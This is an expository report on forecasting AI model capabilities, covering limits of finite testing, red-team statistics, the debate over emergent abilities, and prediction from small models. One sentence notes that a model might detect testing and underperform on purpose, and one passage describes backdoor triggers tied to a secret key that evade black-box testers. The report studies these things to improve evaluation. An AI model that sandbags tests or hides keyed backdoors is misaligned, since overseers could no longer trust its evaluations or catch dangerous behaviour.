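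Under rule 146, for example, most of the pattern looks disordered, but solid blocks of 1s shrink steadily from both ends. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and recorded a 1 only where all three were 1. The grouped cells follow a much simpler rule, number 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1. Someone who wants to know only about the large blocks can use this simpler rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse-graining, and they managed it for 240 of the 256 rules.

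One of the 240 was rule 110, the only rule of this type that they knew to be provably irreducible. Its coarse description was predictable but almost empty, showing only that the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. They could not coarse-grain the other 16 rules, and didn't know whether this was due to limited computing power or something deeper. Irreducibility in the details therefore doesn't rule out prediction at a coarser level, but the predictable features may not be the ones people care about.

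The scaling law for loss is a coarse description of this kind because it predicts a model's loss but none of its individual parameters. None of the proofs discussed here shows that training is irreducible. Even if it were, forecasters would still have to find out whether a given dangerous ability behaves more like the large blocks in rule 146 or like the disorder around them.

### What a finite set of tests can certify

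Forecasts also depend on knowing what existing models can do, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They treat the model as a black box, meaning the tester can choose inputs and see results but cannot look inside.

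Their main impossibility theorem concerns tasks that are strings of $n$ bits, of which there are $2^n$. The tester wants to count the inputs on which the model fails and to be within $M$ of the true number. Wu and colleagues prove that, for large enough $n$, no method using $T$ queries can promise this with a probability of at least two thirds for every model in a broad class if

$T(2M + 1) \le 2^{n-2}$

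In the proof, a coin toss picks one of two models. One never fails, and the other fails only on a block of $2M+1$ neighbouring inputs, placed at random. If the inequality holds, the tester's queries have at most a one-in-four chance of hitting the block, so with probability at least three quarters the tester sees no failures, whichever model was picked. Any count the tester then gives is wrong by more than $M$ for at least one of the two models. The overall chance of error is therefore at least $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{8}$, which is more than one third. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is the same until a query hits the block.

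The same reasoning applies if the rare event is a dangerous success. If a model has one exceptional input among $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, a million different random queries have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The failing model in the proof doesn't need to be complicated, since a small circuit can check whether a number lies between two limits. A tester therefore can't rule out such exceptions by assuming that the model is simple.

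Other kinds of structure do help. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a tester knows that the model computes some parity function, 20 random queries will expose a wrong one with a probability of about 99.9999%. The theorem applies to Boolean circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. It also does not cover a tester who can examine the model's internals.

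Average scores are much easier to establish. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, shows that about 4,600 independently sampled questions are enough to estimate a success rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The number is the same whether the task family has ten thousand members or a trillion, and the tester doesn't have to assume anything about how the model works. But the estimate is valid only for the mix of questions sampled. Wu and colleagues show that if a model will be used in 100 settings with nothing in common, the tester may need about 100 times as many samples to estimate performance in all of them.

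### When repeated failure is evidence of absence

Testing can support the claim that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than some stated rate, which is weaker than a perfect guarantee but stronger than an average score. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, this first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so a tester who sees 299 straight failures can exclude a success rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the same figure for tests that look for harmful outputs and shows how fast the number of tests needed grows as the rate falls.

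| True success rate | Straight failures needed to exclude it | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9.5% |
| 1 in $2^{40}$ | about 3.3 trillion | about 1 in a billion |

A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. After $n$ failures and no successes, the highest plausible success rate is about $3/n$, which never reaches zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that doctors who have seen no complications cannot conclude that there is no risk.

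The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but testers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that fails one variation is likely to fail the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variations per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With ten variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 299 attempts are then equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the tester can exclude only rates above roughly 1.9%. Kaur treats this as an approximation.

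The attempts must also resemble what a real attacker would do. If every attempt uses a weak prompt, 299 failures are evidence only about weak prompts, and someone with a better method may still succeed. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model that definitely has the ability. If the test misses the ability in that model, a negative result on the new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Even a good control can mislead if the new model detects that it is being tested and underperforms.

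Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turn this reasoning into a formal test. The tester chooses a success rate that would be too high and checks whether the results rule it out. Checking after each attempt whether the evidence is already sufficient reduces the attempts needed by up to 40% on average when the capability is absent. They also correct for testing several capabilities at once. With the simplest correction, a developer who wants at most a 5% chance of any false reassurance across the nine dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues needs 517 straight failures on each, instead of 299. Applying their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

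### Rare inputs and useful abilities

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a tester and an attacker each need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An ability that works on one input in a trillion is almost impossible for testers to find, but also almost useless to an attacker who has to search for the input blindly. A model that could help criminals break into many different systems would have to succeed on a much larger share of realistic requests, and ordinary sampling can detect that.

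This symmetry fails if attackers can try far more often than testers. If an ability has a success rate of one in 100,000, a thousand people making 1,000 attempts each would probably find it, but a single tester making 1,000 attempts would miss it 99% of the time. The symmetry also fails if someone later discovers a technique that raises the success rate, so a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

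An attacker may also already know the exceptional input. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models with a hidden trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. If each test query has a probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting the trigger, a tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ queries for a 95% chance of finding it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trigger can depend on a secret key. A user with the key can then set off the triggered behaviour every time, while a tester without it has practically no chance of doing so.

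A planted backdoor of this kind is an exception, because it is very useful to one person and nearly invisible to everyone else. But somebody designed it, whereas most capability forecasts concern abilities that nobody planned. Srivastava also finds that when testers can look inside the model, the number of samples they need depends on how accurately their tools detect the hidden state, rather than on how rare the trigger is in testing.

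These theorems give little reason to think that testers must always be surprised by abilities broad enough to be useful to an attacker without such a key. Forecasters also can't test the next model, because it doesn't exist yet. Suppose today's model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts will see no successes 97% of the time and may record the ability as absent. With 30,000 attempts, the tester should see about three. Repeating the larger test on several generations of models could reveal a rising success rate where a smaller test finds no successes. The trend would provide a warning only if success rates rise steadily enough from one model to the next, which has to be tested by experiment.

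## Sudden jumps with scale, and whether scoring creates them

Many abilities seem not to improve steadily from one model to the next. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, which Ganguli and colleagues had already reported, is one example. Google's language model LaMDA made a similar jump, but at about $10^{23}$ training operations, compared with about $2 \times 10^{22}$ for GPT-3.

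In one of their cases, the trend misled experts who had seen it. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a differently designed model of similar size. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later scored above chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

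### Sharp, unexpected and unpredictable

Wei and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. People who repeat this conclusion often confuse three ideas. A change is sharp if the score changes a lot over a small change in scale, unexpected if nobody forecast it, and unpredictable if nothing available beforehand would have supported a good forecast. Only unpredictability bears on whether forecasting error is permanent.

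Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether it can be forecast. Water boils suddenly but predictably, and a slowly rising score can surprise people who weren't measuring it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) criticises the 2022 definition for giving the false impression that only sudden abilities are emergent. It also makes a much stronger claim, that we probably can't know which abilities a model will have without training it. The argument rests partly on an analogy with cellular automata. But Israeli and Goldenfeld found simple rules for the large-scale behaviour of most of the automata they studied, so the analogy doesn't rule out forecasts of a model's broad abilities.

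The scale at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. Researchers also first found that training a model to follow written instructions improved its performance on new tasks only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. A forecaster who knows only the next model's size is therefore missing part of what determines its abilities.

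### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three computer scientists at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Language models write in tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. The argument has four steps:

1. As the number of parameters $N$ grows, the loss per token falls smoothly, for example as $\ell(N) = (c/N)^{\alpha}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants.
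2. The probability of getting a token right is $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, so it rises smoothly towards 1.
3. The researcher gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If errors are independent, the probability of this is $p^L$.
4. When $L$ is large, $p^L$ stays close to zero until $p$ is high and then climbs steeply.

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
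|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

Between the first row and the last, the chance of getting a token right rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of a perfect 20-token answer rises about seventyfold. Counting wrong tokens instead would have shown steady progress.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. At $p = 0.80$, the model gives a perfect 20-token answer about once in 87 attempts, so it scores zero on a 50-question test more than half the time. Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect, because a gradual rise looks like a single step if nobody trained the sizes in between.

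Wei and colleagues partly anticipated this argument. They noted that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual improvement, but pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute these jumps to scoring. A multiple-choice question usually earns full credit if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a failure into a success. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the overall score jumps.

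### Removing jumps and making new ones

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy appeared to jump. The team then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. On this score, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies.

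They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests. More than 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had marked by hand occurred under exact-match or multiple-choice grading. Both are common ways to score a test, so this share alone doesn't prove that they caused the jumps. A direct check on LaMDA is better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared when the team rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the truth.

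"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also shows that the choice of scoring can create jumps where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

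These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump from smooth progress, but not that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so they could not rescore PaLM's success on Word in Context. They also warn that with some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, BIG-Bench offers about 88,000 combinations, and a few will contain a jump by chance.

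### Thresholds that remain under smoother scores

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the GPT-3 results are less smooth than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest. The graph with extra test problems has a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. There was also no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so no choice of score could show what happened in between. The survey also objects to token edit distance, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 to 4237 + 5487 has made only a one-token error but is wrong by 7,000.

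Some jumps also remain when researchers give partial credit. Berti and colleagues cite four tasks, including French-to-English translation as measured by BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. The translation example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU, although it gives partial credit, changes sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly.

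Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss got nearly the same scores.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team suggests that these tests are harder than the rest.

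Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with two continuous metrics. The probability that the models assigned to the right answer also stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before that threshold, but they argue that this improvement was not progress on the exam. On a four-option test whose right answers are spread evenly, a model that always chooses A with complete confidence scores 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models did not achieve one until they passed the threshold.

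They apply the same criticism to the LaMDA result. They calculated the score that guessing would get on the four tasks, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. On this reading, the smooth curves mostly show smaller models getting better at expressing ignorance.

The thresholds that Du and colleagues found are bends in the curve, since scores climbed gradually once loss fell below 2.2. The main difficulty for a forecaster is that the curve is flat before the bend, so there is no slope to extend. The team applied the continuous metrics only to the two exams, so exact-match scoring might still explain the mathematics thresholds.

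If a forecaster knew the threshold in advance, the scaling law would give the compute at which the ability begins to appear. Setting $L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$ equal to a threshold loss $\eta$ gives

$C^{*} = \left(\dfrac{a}{\eta - E}\right)^{1/b}$

Du and colleagues do the equivalent calculation for model size. In this sense, an ability that appears suddenly can be predictable. But they found the threshold of 2.2 by watching models cross it, and the figure applies only to their data and tokenization method. The formula is also very sensitive to errors in $\eta - E$. With $b = 0.05$, a 5% error changes the predicted compute by a factor of about 2.7. Loss also doesn't always determine ability. The survey cites work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

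### When the harm is all-or-nothing

Even if a smoother score removes a jump from the graph, the harm may still arrive suddenly. Suppose an attack on a computer system takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. An attempt with 19 correct steps does no damage, so exact match is the right way to score the danger. If each step's reliability rises from 90% to 99%, the attack's success rate rises from one in eight to four in five. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people care about, and that they know of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind.

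The smooth score can still help, because a forecaster may be able to predict the reliability of each step and convert it into a rate of successful attacks. But small errors grow in the conversion. If the forecast for each step is 95%, give or take two percentage points, the forecast for a 20-step attack ranges from 23% to 54%.

The conversion from per-step accuracy to success rate also depends on how errors cluster. If 95% of steps are correct on average and errors are independent, the formula $p^L$ gives a 20-step attack a success rate of 36%. With the same average, no attack succeeds if every attempt contains exactly one wrong step, and 95% succeed if 19 attempts in 20 are perfect and the other gets every step wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is false for real models and use it only as an approximation. An AI agent that notices its mistakes and tries again would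 depart from the formula still further.

A forecaster therefore has to measure complete successes as well as single steps, on enough models to learn how the two are related. The smooth score must also measure what success depends on. Du and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the correct answers to multiple-choice questions as training went on. This looked like gradual learning, but for most of training the probabilities of the wrong answers rose too. The two diverged only near the end, and choosing the right option depends on the difference between them.

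### A smooth curve drawn afterwards

Schaeffer and colleagues drew smooth curves through GPT-3's results when the largest model already existed, so they explained a jump without forecasting it. Many smooth curves pass close to the scores of three small models, and these curves can give very different predictions for a fourth model 26 times larger. A forecaster doesn't yet have the fourth score, which is needed to rule out the curves that miss it.

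Wei and colleagues ran into this problem with six BIG-Bench tasks. The models' loss on the correct answers fell even at sizes where their scores were still near chance. The drop was a sign that something was changing, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would rise. A curve counts as a forecast only if it is based on smaller models alone and the forecaster records the prediction before anyone tests the larger model.

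Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that forecasters use continuous scores and, where a pass-or-fail score is unavoidable, enough test problems to detect low success rates. This advice still stands, and forecasters who follow it will avoid some false surprises. Experiments with small models can test whether they can also predict the remaining jumps.

### Population studies and theories of thresholds

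Research in 2025 and 2026 has made the dispute more precise but has not settled it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores changed continuously with size, sometimes in waves, and declined among the largest models on three of the harder benchmarks. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't produce a jump at the same point in every model, but weaker evidence about any one family of models. If each family jumps at a different size, as the comparison of PaLM with LaMDA and GPT-3 suggests, an average over thousands of models will look smooth.

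As evidence that some thresholds are real, the survey describes experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. There was also a critical model size, and both thresholds appeared in the loss, which is a continuous measure. The team explains the thresholds by treating the model as a learner that divides its limited capacity optimally between the biographies and the web text. Such a theory could one day let researchers calculate thresholds in advance.

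For some artificial tasks, that is already possible. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the view that emergence is a mirage. The jump is sharp but also predictable, since anyone who knows the required number of layers can tell which models will fail.

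*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on the mathematics of deep learning, sets out a theory that would explain how overall loss can fall smoothly while one ability appears suddenly. In this theory, a model learns skills one at a time, starting with those it needs most often, and skill $i$ is needed for a fraction $p_i$ of predictions. The loss is then roughly the sum of $p_i$ over the skills not yet learned. Learning a skill needed once in 100,000 predictions might lower the loss from 0.20000 to 0.19999, which nobody would notice, but the model would go from failing to passing a test of that skill alone. The theory is simplified, but it supports the premise that the scaling law for loss does not determine which abilities a model will have.

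Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how both sides use the word "emergence". In physics, a property is emergent if a new and simpler description of the system becomes possible, even without an abrupt change. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict. Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to look for new, simpler structure inside a network before they call an ability emergent.

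### A test for a genuine jump

Zhao separates jumps that come from the metric, transitions that are steep but continuous in any finite model, and the formation of a new internal mechanism. He recommends trying a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and looking for changes inside the network. Combined with the lessons of the GPT-3 dispute, this gives a test with five parts:

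1. **Enough models.** Researchers train several sizes on both sides of the jump, using the same data and methods. They repeat each size with different seeds, because identical designs can split into successes and failures by chance.
2. **Enough questions.** The test is large enough to tell a low success rate from zero.
3. **A relevant continuous score.** The jump remains under a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers compare that score with what a well-calibrated guesser would get.
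4. **Separate groups and prompts.** The jump appears within groups of similarly difficult questions and under different prompts. An average over easy and hard questions can stay flat and then rise if the easy scores get worse while the hard ones improve.
5. **A mechanism.** Researchers identify a part of the network whose removal takes the ability away and whose restoration brings it back, or they prove that smaller models cannot do the task.

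A jump that passes the first four parts is unlikely to be an artefact of scoring, and the fifth can explain why it happened. GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't pass, because too few model sizes were tested, extra problems revealed low but real success rates, and at least one continuous score rose smoothly. The MMLU threshold does better, since it appeared on about 14,000 questions and under a continuous score, but Du and colleagues did not identify a mechanism. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not yet been tested for one.

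Several measures changing together can also strengthen the case that a jump is real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. One badly chosen metric could not explain that pattern. But such measures may all reflect a single change in the text a model writes, so they are not fully independent evidence of a change inside the network.

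A jump can pass all five parts and still be predictable, as in the retrieval problem. To show that a jump was unpredictable, researchers would have to state what the forecasters were allowed to observe, collect their forecasts before training the larger model, and find that even the best methods did no better than a guess based on how often such jumps occur. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Du and colleagues ran such a test. Their results support premise 3, that some abilities leave little trace in earlier scores, but do not establish premise 5, that no other observation would have helped.

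## Predicting a large model's abilities from smaller models

Small models may contain signs of what a larger one will do even when their scores stay flat as size increases, because a coarse test, or one that uses only ordinary prompts, can miss those signs. Researchers who take this view expect surprises to become rarer as measurement improves, and several teams have tried to support it with forecasts.

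A convincing forecast would be made from smaller models before anyone tests the larger one, and would give a range of uncertainty that later proved about right. It would also have to be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the usual score on similar tests, and predict far enough ahead to be useful. A method that works only when the next model uses 10% more computing power would give almost no warning.

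Most published studies are backtests, which meet a weaker standard. Researchers set aside the scores of existing large models and try to predict them from smaller models. This is much harder than drawing a curve through every point, but the researchers can look up the answers, so they may adjust the method until it works.

### Extending a curve from small models

The most common method has two steps, from computing power to loss and from loss to score. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe a widely used S-shaped curve for the second step:

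$y = b + \dfrac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$

Here $y$ is the score, $L$ the loss, $b$ the score from guessing and $a$ the most a model can gain over guessing. A model achieves half of that gain when its loss falls to $L_0$, and $k$ sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls. Suppose $b$ is 25%, $a$ is 65 percentage points, $k$ is 10 and $L_0$ is 2.0. A model with a loss of 2.2 then scores about 33%, and a model with a loss of 1.9 scores about 73%. But if every small model has a loss above 2.5, they all score within half a percentage point of guessing, and the forecaster has almost no way to estimate $L_0$.

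A second method is to measure very low success rates by having each model attempt a task many times. If three successive models succeed 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the time, a forecaster can extend the trend and predict 10% for the next. Running so many attempts is expensive, and the estimates are rough. For example, three successes in 30,000 attempts are compatible with any true rate from about 0.002% to 0.03%.

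A third method pools results from many developers' models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a statistical technique to reduce each model's public benchmark scores to a few skill factors. They then related these factors to computing power and to performance on particular tasks. This lets a forecaster use far more models than any one company trains. However, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capability Salience Vector* that the method depends heavily on how varied the benchmarks are. If no benchmark tests a dangerous skill, the factors may not capture it.

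### Fine-tuning weak models to expose an ability early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied the hardest case, in which every available model still scores at about chance. They tested whether fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of one task) would reveal an ability before ordinary prompts do. Fine-tuned models also stayed near chance and then improved, but the improvement started in weaker models than with prompting. When the team used more examples, it started in even weaker models.

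Their forecasting method has four steps:

1. The forecaster takes checkpoints, which are saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, and fine-tunes each one on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data, the scores follow a bent line, $\text{score} = B + A\max(E - L, 0)$. The score stays at $B$ until the loss $L$ falls to $E$, then rises.
3. The forecaster fits a formula for how the bend moves as the number of fine-tuning examples $D$ changes: $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$.
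4. The forecaster extends this formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to improve without any fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested the models on the MMLU exam, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. With ordinary prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or very near chance on all four tests, while the larger models began to improve before their training ended. Using only the smallest model, the team predicted the position of the bend to within 0.1 nats on every test (a nat is the unit of loss when researchers use natural logarithms). The method also gave a probability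 for each possible position, and these probabilities generally peaked near the true one, with some chance that the ability would arrive later.

The team then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and GSM8K, it succeeded with models that had used about a quarter of the training compute at which the ability first appeared. Costa cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of notable models has doubled roughly every six months, which allows a rough conversion of this compute gap into time.

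| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in computing power | Equivalent time if compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These are best cases. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, probably because of noise. The tolerance of 0.1 nats is also wide, since models with 70 billion and about 325 billion parameters differed by 0.15 nats in a later experiment by the same team.

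That experiment used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The three sizes of LLaMA 2, Meta's open model, solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning all three, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model.

The four successful predictions were backtests, and the team compared different formulas for the moving bend on the same four tests. The predictions are still strong evidence against premise 5 for these particular abilities, because a different experiment on the same small models gave useful warning even though the ordinary scores were flat. In Young's terms, the uncertainty was mechanism-reducible, since the forecaster had to gather a different kind of data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language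 Model Capabilities* describes work that gives some independent support, in which training models on the target task made their scores look more predictable.

A fourfold lead is still short for safety planning. Anthropic's earlier policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold scale-up. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but those smaller models had already begun to improve. The researchers also don't know why fine-tuning shifts the point where improvement begins. It may speed up a change inside the model or only bring out an ability that is already there. They warn that the method may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

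### The probabilities of wrong answers

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast even when a model's knowledge grows steadily. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in five families of models and twelve tests. They first measured the probability that a model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. On about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a school science test, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute.

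A multiple-choice score, however, depends on how the right option compares with the wrong ones. When the team rescaled the listed options' probabilities to add up to 100%, only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

A forecaster can correctly predict how much probability a model will assign to the right answer and still not know whether the model will answer correctly. Suppose a model assigns 40% to the right answer on a four-option question. If it divides the other 60% equally, each wrong option gets 20% and the model answers correctly, but if it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly.

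Averaging over many questions doesn't restore the lost predictability. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the score, depending on how close each option is to the right one, so the shifts don't cancel out. Using the Brier score, a smoother score that can remove artificial jumps, didn't restore predictability either.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability a model assigns to every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, so such forecasts may be possible. But even when the right answer had the same probability, the probability of wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone can extrapolate these trends accurately.

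### How many tasks follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. On only 18 tasks (39%) did scores follow a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. On the other 28, scores either got worse as models improved, rose and fell, were very noisy, had no trend or shot up suddenly. The tasks came from well-known collections, including BIG-Bench, so an obscure choice of tests does not explain the low figure.

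Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that small changes in method could reverse a trend. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure each model's loss on the same sample of new text. They tried two samples, one of web pages and one of computer code, on models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of text. They then compared the models' loss with their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when the sample was web pages, but the C4 models scored higher when it was code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. One possible reason is that a model can be bad at predicting code without being bad at conversation.

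The trend can also differ between research projects. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that two teams had both used, and plotted three on which the trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in one project but rose and fell in the other, which offered fewer answer options. One project's scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was easier to see in the other project, which covered a wider range. MMLU scores improved in both projects, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise.

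The 39% are the tasks that fit a straight line, but the other 61% may still be forecastable. Sudden rises don't fit a straight line, yet Snell and colleagues predicted where four of them would begin. Forecasting BoolQ required only a wider range of models. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their result holds under current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulty.

The result is still a serious problem for a forecaster facing a new task, because the small models' scores may not show which kind of trend the task will follow. Performance can improve smoothly across all the available models and then stop improving, even if a curve fits the past scores perfectly.

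### When equal loss means equal ability

Part of the irregularity comes from poorly run experiments, in which researchers tuned the small models too little. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with as few as 4 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. They found that small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law for loss. With 64 they could see one, but it was imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Such searches are practical because a single run with a billion parameters takes about as much compute as 65,000 runs with 4 million.

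Even a well-tuned scaling law becomes unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. The team fitted the same law to several independent sets of 128 runs. The curves agreed at the tested model sizes but diverged for much larger models, mainly because each set gave a different estimate of the lowest possible loss.

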